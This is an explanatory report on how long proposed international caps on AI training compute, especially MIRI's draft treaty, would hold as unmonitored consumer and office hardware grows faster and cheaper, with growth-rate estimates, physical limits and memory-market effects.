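# How long a cap on AI training holds while other computing hardware keeps improving

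## What a training cap covers and what it leaves out

A training cap is a treaty limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers have drafted several treaties with such a cap since 2023, most of them out of concern that AI far more capable than people would escape human control. None is in force as of December 2026. The cap is fixed, but the computers that someone could use to exceed it keep getting faster, cheaper and more numerous. Many of them are gaming machines, office workstations and university servers, which inspectors could not monitor individually. How long a cap holds therefore depends on how much hardware the treaty covers at the start and how quickly the computing power outside it grows.

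The most detailed of the drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, or AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work. It gives numerical limits for both training runs and hardware, so anyone can calculate how far a given set of machines is from breaking the agreement.

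### Training runs and their units

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The parameters are close to random when training starts. A computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run repeats this step a great many times. Developers usually begin with a long run on general text (pre-training) and follow it with shorter runs (post-training) that teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

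Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text: two to compute the output and four to compute the corrections. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^24 FLOP.

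FLOP appeals to treaty drafters mainly because a developer can calculate a training run's total before starting it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a limit that applies only afterwards comes too late if the finished model is dangerous. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so the drafters use FLOP as a proxy for capability.

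FLOP measures an amount of work. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and that speed serves as a unit, the H100-equivalent. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so half the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s then takes

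10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

A training run that takes 64 years on one H100 would take about 23 days on a thousand, assuming the same efficiency per chip. A training cap treats the two runs alike because they use the same amount of computation. In practice the thousand chips are the worry, so a treaty also needs a cluster limit, which restricts how much computing capacity people may hold together without registration and monitoring.

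### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and, for models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance to an international technical body, submit the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. The technical body could authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The thresholds are starting values, and the body's director could change them immediately for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk.

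The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents of speed or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so sixteen of them reach both limits exactly. Member states would have 120 days to register every larger cluster and bring it into monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over any network.

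The drafters acknowledge that their choice of 10^24 FLOP was partly a guess, because no one knows what size of run would produce a dangerous system. They put the cap slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better training methods. The largest runs were already well beyond that. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Under this treaty, "matching the frontier" can therefore mean matching the largest run it allows or the largest run made before the freeze, which was at least ten times larger.

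The limit is lower for existing models because developers have published many of them. A treaty cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, though it can try to stop large modifications. Scher and colleagues set the monitoring threshold at a level that hobbyists would not cross by accident and at which models have so far seemed harmless.

The limit of sixteen chips is based mostly on the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The drafters judged it acceptable for a group to reach the lower threshold in a week, and thought two years was long enough to make reaching the upper one impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all individuals can afford. MIRI compares the set to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A lower limit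 would give more protection but would require inspectors to find even smaller sets of chips. The drafters nevertheless acknowledge that the limit may have to fall to eight.

The two-year figure assumes that the run uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, the run takes four years. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP towards the training cap, but it weights a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, so the chip has the same rating in either format. Using shorter numbers therefore speeds up the run without adding to registered capacity. On chips that process 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, sixteen H100-equivalents would need one year, provided that developers can train good models at that precision.

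The same arithmetic gives a less reassuring result for existing models. An owner with sixteen H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, without any improvement in hardware. The run would be illegal without approval because it would pass the monitoring threshold after the first week, but no inspector would be there to notice.

The draft treaty's training cap applies to everyone, whatever machine they use. The cluster limit only determines whose machines inspectors monitor. Hardware below that limit is uncovered compute, which the treaty neither registers nor monitors, though its owners must still obey the cap. Apart from the law, they are constrained by how long a large run would take. Scher and colleagues explicitly rely on this constraint, arguing that the cluster limit would make an illegally large run "infeasibly slow" on unmonitored hardware.

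### Other caps, and thresholds that are not caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an earlier cap at 10^24 FLOP. It would ban AI systems above that threshold and regulate them from 10^21, with a yearly conference to review the ban, on the expectation that the thresholds would have to come down as algorithms improved. States would report large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft doesn't specify how large. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that leaves out most of the arithmetic in a modern training run, which uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. MIRI's rule avoids the problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

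Thresholds in more recent drafts differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, where both authors work, compares eight proposals and finds thresholds in four. Besides MIRI's draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table below adds Miotti's draft of 2023. Its last column, calculated from the thresholds, shows how long the largest cluster that needs no licence or monitoring would take to reach the prohibited amount of training compute, assuming 8-bit training at half the rated speed and thresholds stated in 16-bit operations.

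| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated from | Hardware regulated from | Time to reach the prohibited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | no figure | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | about 320 years |
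| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | about 32 years |

A higher cap is much harder for outside hardware to reach, so on this measure MIRI's draft looks the most fragile of the three for which this can be calculated. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a cap of 10^27 FLOP lasts longer because it permits runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's draft does. If a run of 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, the extra centuries would not help, because the higher cap would allow that run from the start.

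Existing laws also set thresholds in FLOP, but they do not cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. A developer who crosses either threshold takes on duties, such as publishing safety plans or reporting serious incidents, but may keep training. California's threshold may not last, because a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws.

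The proposals to restrain AI development that drew attention in the autumn of 2026 set limits on things other than training compute. In September, the American legislators Sanders and Casar proposed in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to outlaw superintelligence, defined by what a system can do, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary of the bill has no FLOP figure. The bill would also commit the government to seek international agreements on a ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress.

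Two months later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, the heads of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thought the proposal amounted to no limit at all.

Another approach is to restrict how AI companies divide up their computing. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies might have to devote at least 70% of it to serving customers and 25% to safety research done in the open. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping the share used for making models more capable at 15%, and estimated that this would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. None of these measures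 sets a fixed amount of computing for outside hardware to match. A company held to 15% of its chips may train larger models every time it buys more of them, and a limit on capability can't be stated in FLOP until someone works out how much training that capability takes.

### Coverage by chip type and coverage by capacity

A treaty with a cluster limit has to state which hardware counts towards it, and there are broadly two ways to do so. One is to name types of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten do this in their analysis, which covers AI accelerators (the specialised chips that fill AI data centres) and excludes consumer graphics cards and CPUs (the general-purpose processors found in every computer). They leave open whether the excluded chips could support a violation. If they could, a treaty that named only accelerators would not stop them from being used this way. A warehouse with ten thousand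 gaming cards would be legal and unregistered, and so would a larger one built the next year.

The alternative is to count computing capacity, regardless of which chips supply it. Scher and colleagues argue that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their proposal doesn't depend on one. Owners would have to register any set of chips that could train or run AI models and exceeds the limit, which exempts only small holdings.

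Under a rule based on chip type, the largest uncovered cluster grows with the industry, whereas a capacity rule holds it at 16 H100-equivalents for as long as the limit stays there, however cheap chips become. Better hardware makes a cluster of that capacity physically smaller, cheaper and easier to hide, and lets many more people own one, but it doesn't make the cluster faster, apart from the gain from using shorter numbers. The danger then comes from owners who secretly exceed the limit and from groups who combine clusters that are each too small to require registration.

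MIRI's draft does not apply the capacity rule throughout. Its controls on chip production and sales apply specifically to AI chips, and member states may trade other advanced chips freely among themselves. The definition of a covered cluster also begins with "any set of AI chips", so someone could argue that a cluster of CPUs is not covered. The drafters' commentary and examples suggest that it is, and the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

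The two rules treat gaming cards differently. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a gaming card counts as between a tenth and a third of an H100-equivalent. A rule that exempts consumer cards never covers them, however many are used together. Under the capacity rule, one card is far below the limits, but a room of 50 to 160 cards would exceed the speed limit. The memory limit may apply sooner, because high-end gaming cards often carry 24 gigabytes, and 54 of those exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit even if each card is slow.

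A rule that names only AI accelerators would not cover a university's CPU cluster. Under the capacity rule, the university would have to register the cluster if its servers' combined speed exceeded the limit, which works out to 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If each server performs 10 trillion (an assumption for illustration), the university could run more than 1,500 of them without registering. If newer servers perform 100 trillion, it could run only 158. Upgrading the servers could therefore bring the cluster under monitoring even if nobody at the university was interested in AI.

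Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters. A covered national supercomputer could continue its scientific work, and inspectors could adjust their methods to how sensitive it is and how likely it is to be used for AI. A rule based on chip type, by contrast, would not cover a supercomputer built entirely from CPUs, even if it were the fastest in the country.

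A treaty that registered every AI accelerator would cover an office with eight H100s. MIRI's would not, because eight H100s are half its cluster limit. Training on them would take about 15 days to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the cap. Adding eight more would bring the office exactly to the limit, which is still permitted, and another eight would exceed it. If the owner instead links the original eight with those of a dozen similar offices over the internet to train one model, the combined network is by definition a covered cluster and the group has broken the agreement, even though no office has hardware that its owner had to register.

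A forecast for such a cap therefore has to answer three questions. When could a single owner match the largest training run the treaty allows, or the largest made before the freeze, using a permitted set of machines or a larger hidden one? When could many owners do the same by pooling machines that are individually too small to count? How soon will better training methods produce the same capability from a smaller run, so that nobody needs to match either?

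## How fast hardware outside the cap improves

Published growth rates for computing hardware range from 16% a year to more than 60%. Over ten years, the lowest rate gives a 4-fold gain and the highest more than 100-fold, so a forecast of when outside machines could match a capped run depends heavily on which rate it uses. The rates differ mainly because they measure different things, and only some apply to gaming cards and office computers.

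### Four kinds of growth

Speed per chip is the FLOP/s of a single device. Price-performance is that speed divided by the device's inflation-adjusted price. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, speed per chip has doubled but a buyer with a fixed budget has gained nothing. Units sold per year is a count of devices, whatever their speed. Installed capacity is the combined speed of every device still in use, so it depends on several years of past sales:

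installed capacity in year t = Σ (units sold in year t − a) × (speed per unit in year t − a), for a = 0, 1, …, L − 1

Here L is the number of years a device stays in use. Speed per unit is the average over all devices sold that year, which is usually well below the speed of the best chip on the market. A more careful version would multiply each year's sales by the fraction of devices still working.

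Suppose that manufacturers sell ten million gaming cards every year, each card lasts five years, and each year's cards are 30% faster than the last. Fifty million cards are in use, but because most are older and slower, their combined speed equals that of about 32 million new ones. If people kept their cards for eight years, the number in use would rise by 60%, but capacity would rise by only 20% because the extra cards would be the oldest and slowest.

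With constant sales, capacity in this example grows 30% a year, the same rate as speed per card. If sales also grew 10% a year, capacity would grow 43% a year. If new cards stopped getting faster, capacity would still rise 58% over four years as buyers replaced their older cards.

Computing capacity in AI data centres has recently grown more from higher spending than from better chips. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has been growing by roughly half each year, so most of the increase must have come from buying more chips. Applying the 2.6-fold figure to home computers would badly overstate their growth, because spending on them isn't doubling every year.

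Price-performance is the measure to use when forecasting what one owner could build on a fixed budget. For pooled training, the measure is installed capacity, because most participants would use machines they already own. Speed per chip matters mostly for hiding a cluster, since it determines how many devices the cluster has to contain.

### What a dollar buys

The longest record that includes gaming hardware is Epoch AI's study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs are the chips in gaming cards and, in more specialised forms such as the H100, in AI data centres. Epoch AI divided each GPU's speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year.

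For the 26 cards in the data that had been used in machine learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, or growth of 40% a year. The interval is much wider than for the full set, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and the difference between the two doubling times is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that some of the difference arose because laboratories chose better cards over time, and preferred an estimate of about 2.5 years for the underlying trend. It considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

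Someone assembling a cluster on a budget would presumably buy the best-value cards available, and those improved more slowly. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years, or grew 26% a year. A chart by Ponce, based on the data behind Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), shows faster growth. The best 32-bit speed per dollar of purchase price rose about 100-fold between a gaming card from 2008 and another from 2022, or 39% a year. That figure is based on only the two cards at the ends of the line, so the fitted trend of 26% is better evidence.

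Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is higher, at 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold more therefore count for more, whereas the older study gave every model equal weight.

Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Because the data cover only twelve quarters, the 49% figure depends heavily on this one change of product. A longer comparison in the same analysis gives it some support. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price. That is a 37-fold gain in price-performance over roughly nine years, or about 49% a year.

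The 2026 estimate measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. As with the chip ratings in MIRI's draft, switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise the score, but chips with unusually fast circuits for short numbers still score higher at shorter lengths. Nvidia's B300, for example, is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is 56% higher at 4 bits.

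Epoch AI also used the price of the chip alone. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it used what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, prices an outside buyer could not get. An earlier Epoch AI series divided the cost of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, which is closer to what the owner of a small cluster pays, since the chips need a server to run.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of a single product line. It covers 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while launch prices rose by 15% a year. Together, these imply that speed per dollar grew by 41% a year before adjusting for inflation. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, that adjustment adds about four percentage points. The price trend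 is less certain than the speed trend because launch prices could not be found for about a third of the models and large customers negotiate their own.

The 62% is far above the 36% a year that Rahman calculated from Epoch AI's data in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's data covered about 170 devices from many makers, including some that few people use. Epoch AI also analysed tensor cores separately from the chip's ordinary circuits. Tensor cores are circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply grids of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two kinds of circuit because giving one more space on a chip leaves less for the other. Their approach is better for estimating how fast the leading AI chips have improved, but much of that improvement came from redesigning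 the chips for AI, which a maker can do only once.

For gaming cards, 33% a year is the most defensible starting point. It comes from a large sample that covers fifteen years and includes gaming cards, and it does not depend on what data centres bought. But the data end in 2021 and measure 32-bit speed, which is a poor guide to modern training because training now uses shorter numbers. For the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures, though, Epoch AI found a doubling time of about 2.3 years, which is not significantly different from the 32-bit result. The 49% rate suits small sets of AI chips, such as eight H100s in an office, because their owners buy the same products as data centres.

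### CPUs, phones and consoles

CPUs have improved much more slowly. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* compared scores on Geekbench, a standard speed test, with inflation-adjusted prices from 2006 to 2020, using a processor near the top of the range for value in each year. The score per dollar grew by about 16% a year, doubling every 4.7 years. An earlier AI Impacts estimate, which Epoch AI quotes, put growth in CPU price-performance since 1940 at 35% a year, or tenfold every 7.7 years, so the slowdown is considerable. But Geekbench tests a mixture of tasks, so it may miss some gains in the kind of arithmetic that AI training uses.

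The trend may have weakened further. TechSpot (2025) reported that the average speed of PC processors tested with PassMark, another benchmark, fell in the first two months of 2025, for the first time since records began in 2004. The average covers whatever machines people chose to test, so it could have fallen because more of them bought cheap laptops. Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025) also pointed out that the figure covered only 41 days. The same data showed no change in the fastest desktop processor for three years, which is harder to attribute to the choice of machines tested.

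There seems to be no comparable series for phones or games consoles. Phone chips come from the same kinds of factory as other processors, so a rate between the 16% for CPUs and the 33% for GPUs is a reasonable assumption. Consoles improve in steps, because a manufacturer sells essentially the same machine for years. If a new console is five times as fast as one released seven years earlier, the average growth is 26% a year, but units sold in the sixth year are no faster than those sold in the first. In the installed-capacity formula, a console's speed per unit should therefore stay flat within each generation and jump at the next.

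### Ten years of compounding

The table extends each measured rate of improvement in price-performance for ten years. The ranges come from the published confidence intervals, which are 95% for the older GPU study and 90% for the 2026 estimate.

| Hardware and period | Speed measured by | Growth per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, 2006–2020 (AI Impacts) | Geekbench score | 16% | 4-fold |
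| Best-value GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 32-bit operations | 26% | 10-fold (7 to 15) |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 32-bit operations | 33% | 17-fold (13 to 22) |
| GPUs used in machine learning, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 32-bit operations | 40% | 28-fold (9 to 90) |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 16-bit operations, no inflation adjustment | 41% | 31-fold |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | Bit-operations | 49% | 54-fold (22 to 159) |

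The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered cost about $500,000 in 2025. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, hardware of the same speed will cost about $30,000 in 2035. If it improves by 49% a year, the hardware will cost a little over $9,000. A keen hobbyist could afford $9,000, while $30,000 is the price of a car, so the rate makes a real difference to how many people could own this much hardware.

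The ranges cover only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to past data. They also depend on the trend continuing, which a treaty restricting chip development could prevent. Prices can also rise for a while, as graphics card prices did during the memory shortage that TechSpot (2026) followed from late 2025.

### Gains that cannot be repeated

Some of the past growth came from changes that are hard to repeat, especially the move to shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 gives a 4-fold gain, equal to about five years of ordinary progress at the 33% rate. Little further gain is possible after that, because a number needs at least one bit and training becomes harder well before numbers get that short.

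One version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has AI performance rising 1,000-fold between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit operations on the older chip with 4-bit operations on the newer one. The newer figure also assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the rated speed by skipping zeros when half the values are zero. Together these differences inflate the gain by a factor of eight, and without them it is about 130-fold. The uncorrected figure implies growth of 138% a year, so a forecaster who applied it to gaming cards would expect a gain of nearly 6,000-fold in ten years.

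Tensor cores and built-in support for 16-bit numbers brought another jump, which Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest Nvidia chip grew by 69% a year between 2007 and 2025, or about 48% a year if one tenfold jump is removed. Epoch AI, using its hardware database, estimates that raw operations per second grew by only about 20% a year, before counting the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. If chip designers found no further gains of this sort, 20% a year would be a sensible low estimate for growth in speed per chip, or 6-fold over ten years.

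### Memory

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies it with data. Across the 102 Nvidia models, the amount of memory and its bandwidth, the rate at which it delivers data, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth therefore rose by about 32% a year. If that continued for ten years, a program would have to do 17 times as many operations on each piece of data it fetches to keep the chip busy. Developers can partly compensate by processing more text in each training step, but a forecast that assumes chips will keep reaching the same fraction of their rated speed is optimistic.

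The gap is probably wider for gaming cards, which use cheaper memory, called GDDR, instead of the stacked memory in the best data-centre chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in data-centre models that also use GDDR, bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 5% a year and memory per dollar by 11%. In ten years, a dollar would buy about 1.6 times as much bandwidth and three times as much memory, against 17 times as much arithmetic. Gaming cards bought purely for their FLOP/s might therefore sit idle most of the time while data moves to and from memory.

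This is a long-run average, and memory has recently grown faster than speed in Nvidia's chips. The B300, released in 2025, has 270 gigabytes of memory, 3.4 times as much as an H100, but only about 2.3 times the 16-bit speed. Under MIRI's cluster limit, an owner of B300s would reach the memory threshold at four chips and the speed threshold at seven.

### Smaller transistors

For decades, chips have become faster mainly because transistors, the switches that carry out a chip's logic, have shrunk, so more of them fit in the same area. That shrinking is slowing. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, noted that the time between generations of manufacturing technology is increasing. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that basic dimensions would level off around 2028.

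Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, it finds that transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the progress in speed, then extends both trends to their limits. In its projection, transistors stop shrinking at somewhere between 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and 3 nanometres. Designers can still add cores for a while by using fewer transistors in each, until a core has too few to work well. In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033, after which the model has no source of further growth.

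The resulting ceiling for one GPU, without tensor cores, is between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second at 32-bit precision. The gaming card at the end of Ponce's chart, which sold for about $1,000 in 2022, performs more than 5 × 10^13. Speed could therefore rise 2-fold to 20-fold from the 2022 level. At 33% a year, a 20-fold gain would take until about 2033. If the model is right, a ten-year projection made today at that constant rate would run past the ceiling.

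Epoch AI's estimate may well be too pessimistic. It left out chips built in several layers and entirely different kinds of computer, and it assumed that designers would not get far below the historical minimum of transistors per core. But it also did not model heat separately, which could make the true limit lower. The other estimates Epoch AI cites allow more growth. A 2021 analysis by Veedrac found room for transistors to become 20 to 100 times denser, though the upper figure depends on whether stacking layers works. That would sustain growth of 33% a year for 11 to 16 years from 2021.

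Cotra's 2020 forecast went much further, with the price of computation levelling off only after a millionfold improvement. The forecast included gains from smaller transistors, more specialised chips and cheaper production. A millionfold gain would take 49 years at 33% a year. Cheaper production could matter a great deal for a treaty, because chips that have stopped getting faster can still get cheaper once their maker has paid for the factory and no longer has to replace the design every two years.

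### Energy

The other physical limit is the energy that each operation uses. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient chips could become with the technology in nearly all current processors, which is called CMOS. They identified two main costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

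"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" sets a plausible range for each term, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage and 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers, and draws combinations at random. Its central estimate is a ceiling of about 207 times the energy efficiency of an H100. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so a ceiling of 40 or 1,000 times would not be surprising. The estimate excludes reversible computing, which would recover energy that present chips lose as heat but would need a fundamental redesign.

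Rahman estimates in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that efficiency doubles every two years. At that rate, starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central ceiling around 2037, or between about 2033 and 2042 if the ceiling is a factor of five lower or higher. Recent progress looks slower. After accounting for power draw, which is up to 1,100 watts for the B300 and 700 for the H100, the B300 is about 45% more efficient at 16-bit arithmetic after three years, or 13% a year. Nvidia put much of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic instead.

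An older paper, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), estimated that CPUs would reach a more basic limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information, within 15 to 60 years. It assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, as it had from 1946 to 2009. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000, and at that rate CPUs would reach the limit considerably later.

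Efficiency matters particularly for machines in homes and offices, because they cannot draw much more power than they do now. An ordinary expansion card can use about 300 watts before it needs special cabling, and 60 of the 102 models that Del Sozzo and colleagues examined were rated between 200 and 300 watts. If efficiency stopped improving, a data centre could compensate by building a bigger power supply, but a desktop computer's speed would soon level off.

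Training also costs at least as much as the electricity it uses, however cheap the chips become. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its purchase price in 2023. For a run at MIRI's training cap of 10^24 FLOP, sixteen H100s working for four years in 16-bit arithmetic would use about 390,000 kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling, at a cost of $39,000. At the central ceiling for efficiency, the electricity for the same run would cost less than $200, or less than $1,000 if the ceiling were five times lower. Physical limits could stop hardware from improving in the 2030s, but electricity for a run at the cap could already cost this little by then.

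## How a treaty would change hardware progress

The growth rates measured so far come from years without a cap on AI training. A cap would probably raise them in some ways and lower them in others. With fewer AI chips to make, manufacturers could supply more memory and factory capacity for gaming cards and PCs, and prices would fall. But chip companies would lose revenue that pays for new generations of hardware, and the treaty itself might restrict chip development.

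### Consumer hardware during the AI boom

The surge in AI demand in 2025 and 2026 made consumer hardware more expensive, which suggests that weaker AI demand would make it cheaper. AI demand affects consumer hardware prices mainly through DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. PCs, servers, gaming cards and AI chips use different kinds of DRAM, but a few manufacturers make most DRAM and can shift production from one kind to another.

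The contract prices that large customers pay for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The same article reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, expects a further rise of about 20% in the fourth. Together these increases would triple the price in nine months. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects smaller rises in 2027 but no fall.

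*記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) summarises TrendForce's explanation for rising memory prices. Manufacturers are moving production to server memory, which leaves less for phones and may reduce the supply for PCs in 2027. They are also phasing out GDDR6, an older gaming-card memory, and can make only limited amounts of its successor, GDDR7. AI chips are now the main source of demand even for GDDR7.

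Card prices followed, rising 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, cost at least $5,000 in the United States by September, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reported. In Germany the cheapest one cost over €5,200, about 2.5 times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). For a buyer, that increase cancels about three years of progress at 33% a year.

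Sales took longer to react. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of standalone GPUs were still 14.1% higher than a year earlier (TechSpot, *GPU shipments surged 12% despite weaker PC demand and higher memory costs*, 2026). Card shipments then fell 9.9% to 11.2 million in the third quarter. They usually rise 13.6% at that time of year (Peddie, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, 2026). PC shipments fell further, to 62.7 million, 20.1% below the previous year's level (IDC, *PC Market Woes Continue*, 2026).

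AI demand does not explain the whole drop, because buyers had stocked up earlier in the year to avoid price rises, and IDC also mentions a worsening economy. Card shipments were only 6.6% lower than a year earlier, but in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) forecasts that yearly card sales will fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. There is strong evidence that AI demand raised prices, but the evidence that it reduced the number of machines sold comes mostly from one unusual quarter and a forecast.

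### What freed capacity could add

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) in 2024. Even at 80 gigabytes each, these chips contained enough memory for 18 million gaming cards with 12 gigabytes each, equal to 40% of the number of gaming cards sold in 2025. Manufacturers would have to convert some production lines to make memory for gaming cards instead, because AI chips use stacked memory and gaming cards do not.

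AI companies' share of memory has grown since then. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the major cloud companies will increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Memory would account for 47% of this spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, so the amount they spend on memory would more than double from 2026 to 2027. If a treaty stopped much of that spending, memory makers would need other customers quickly.

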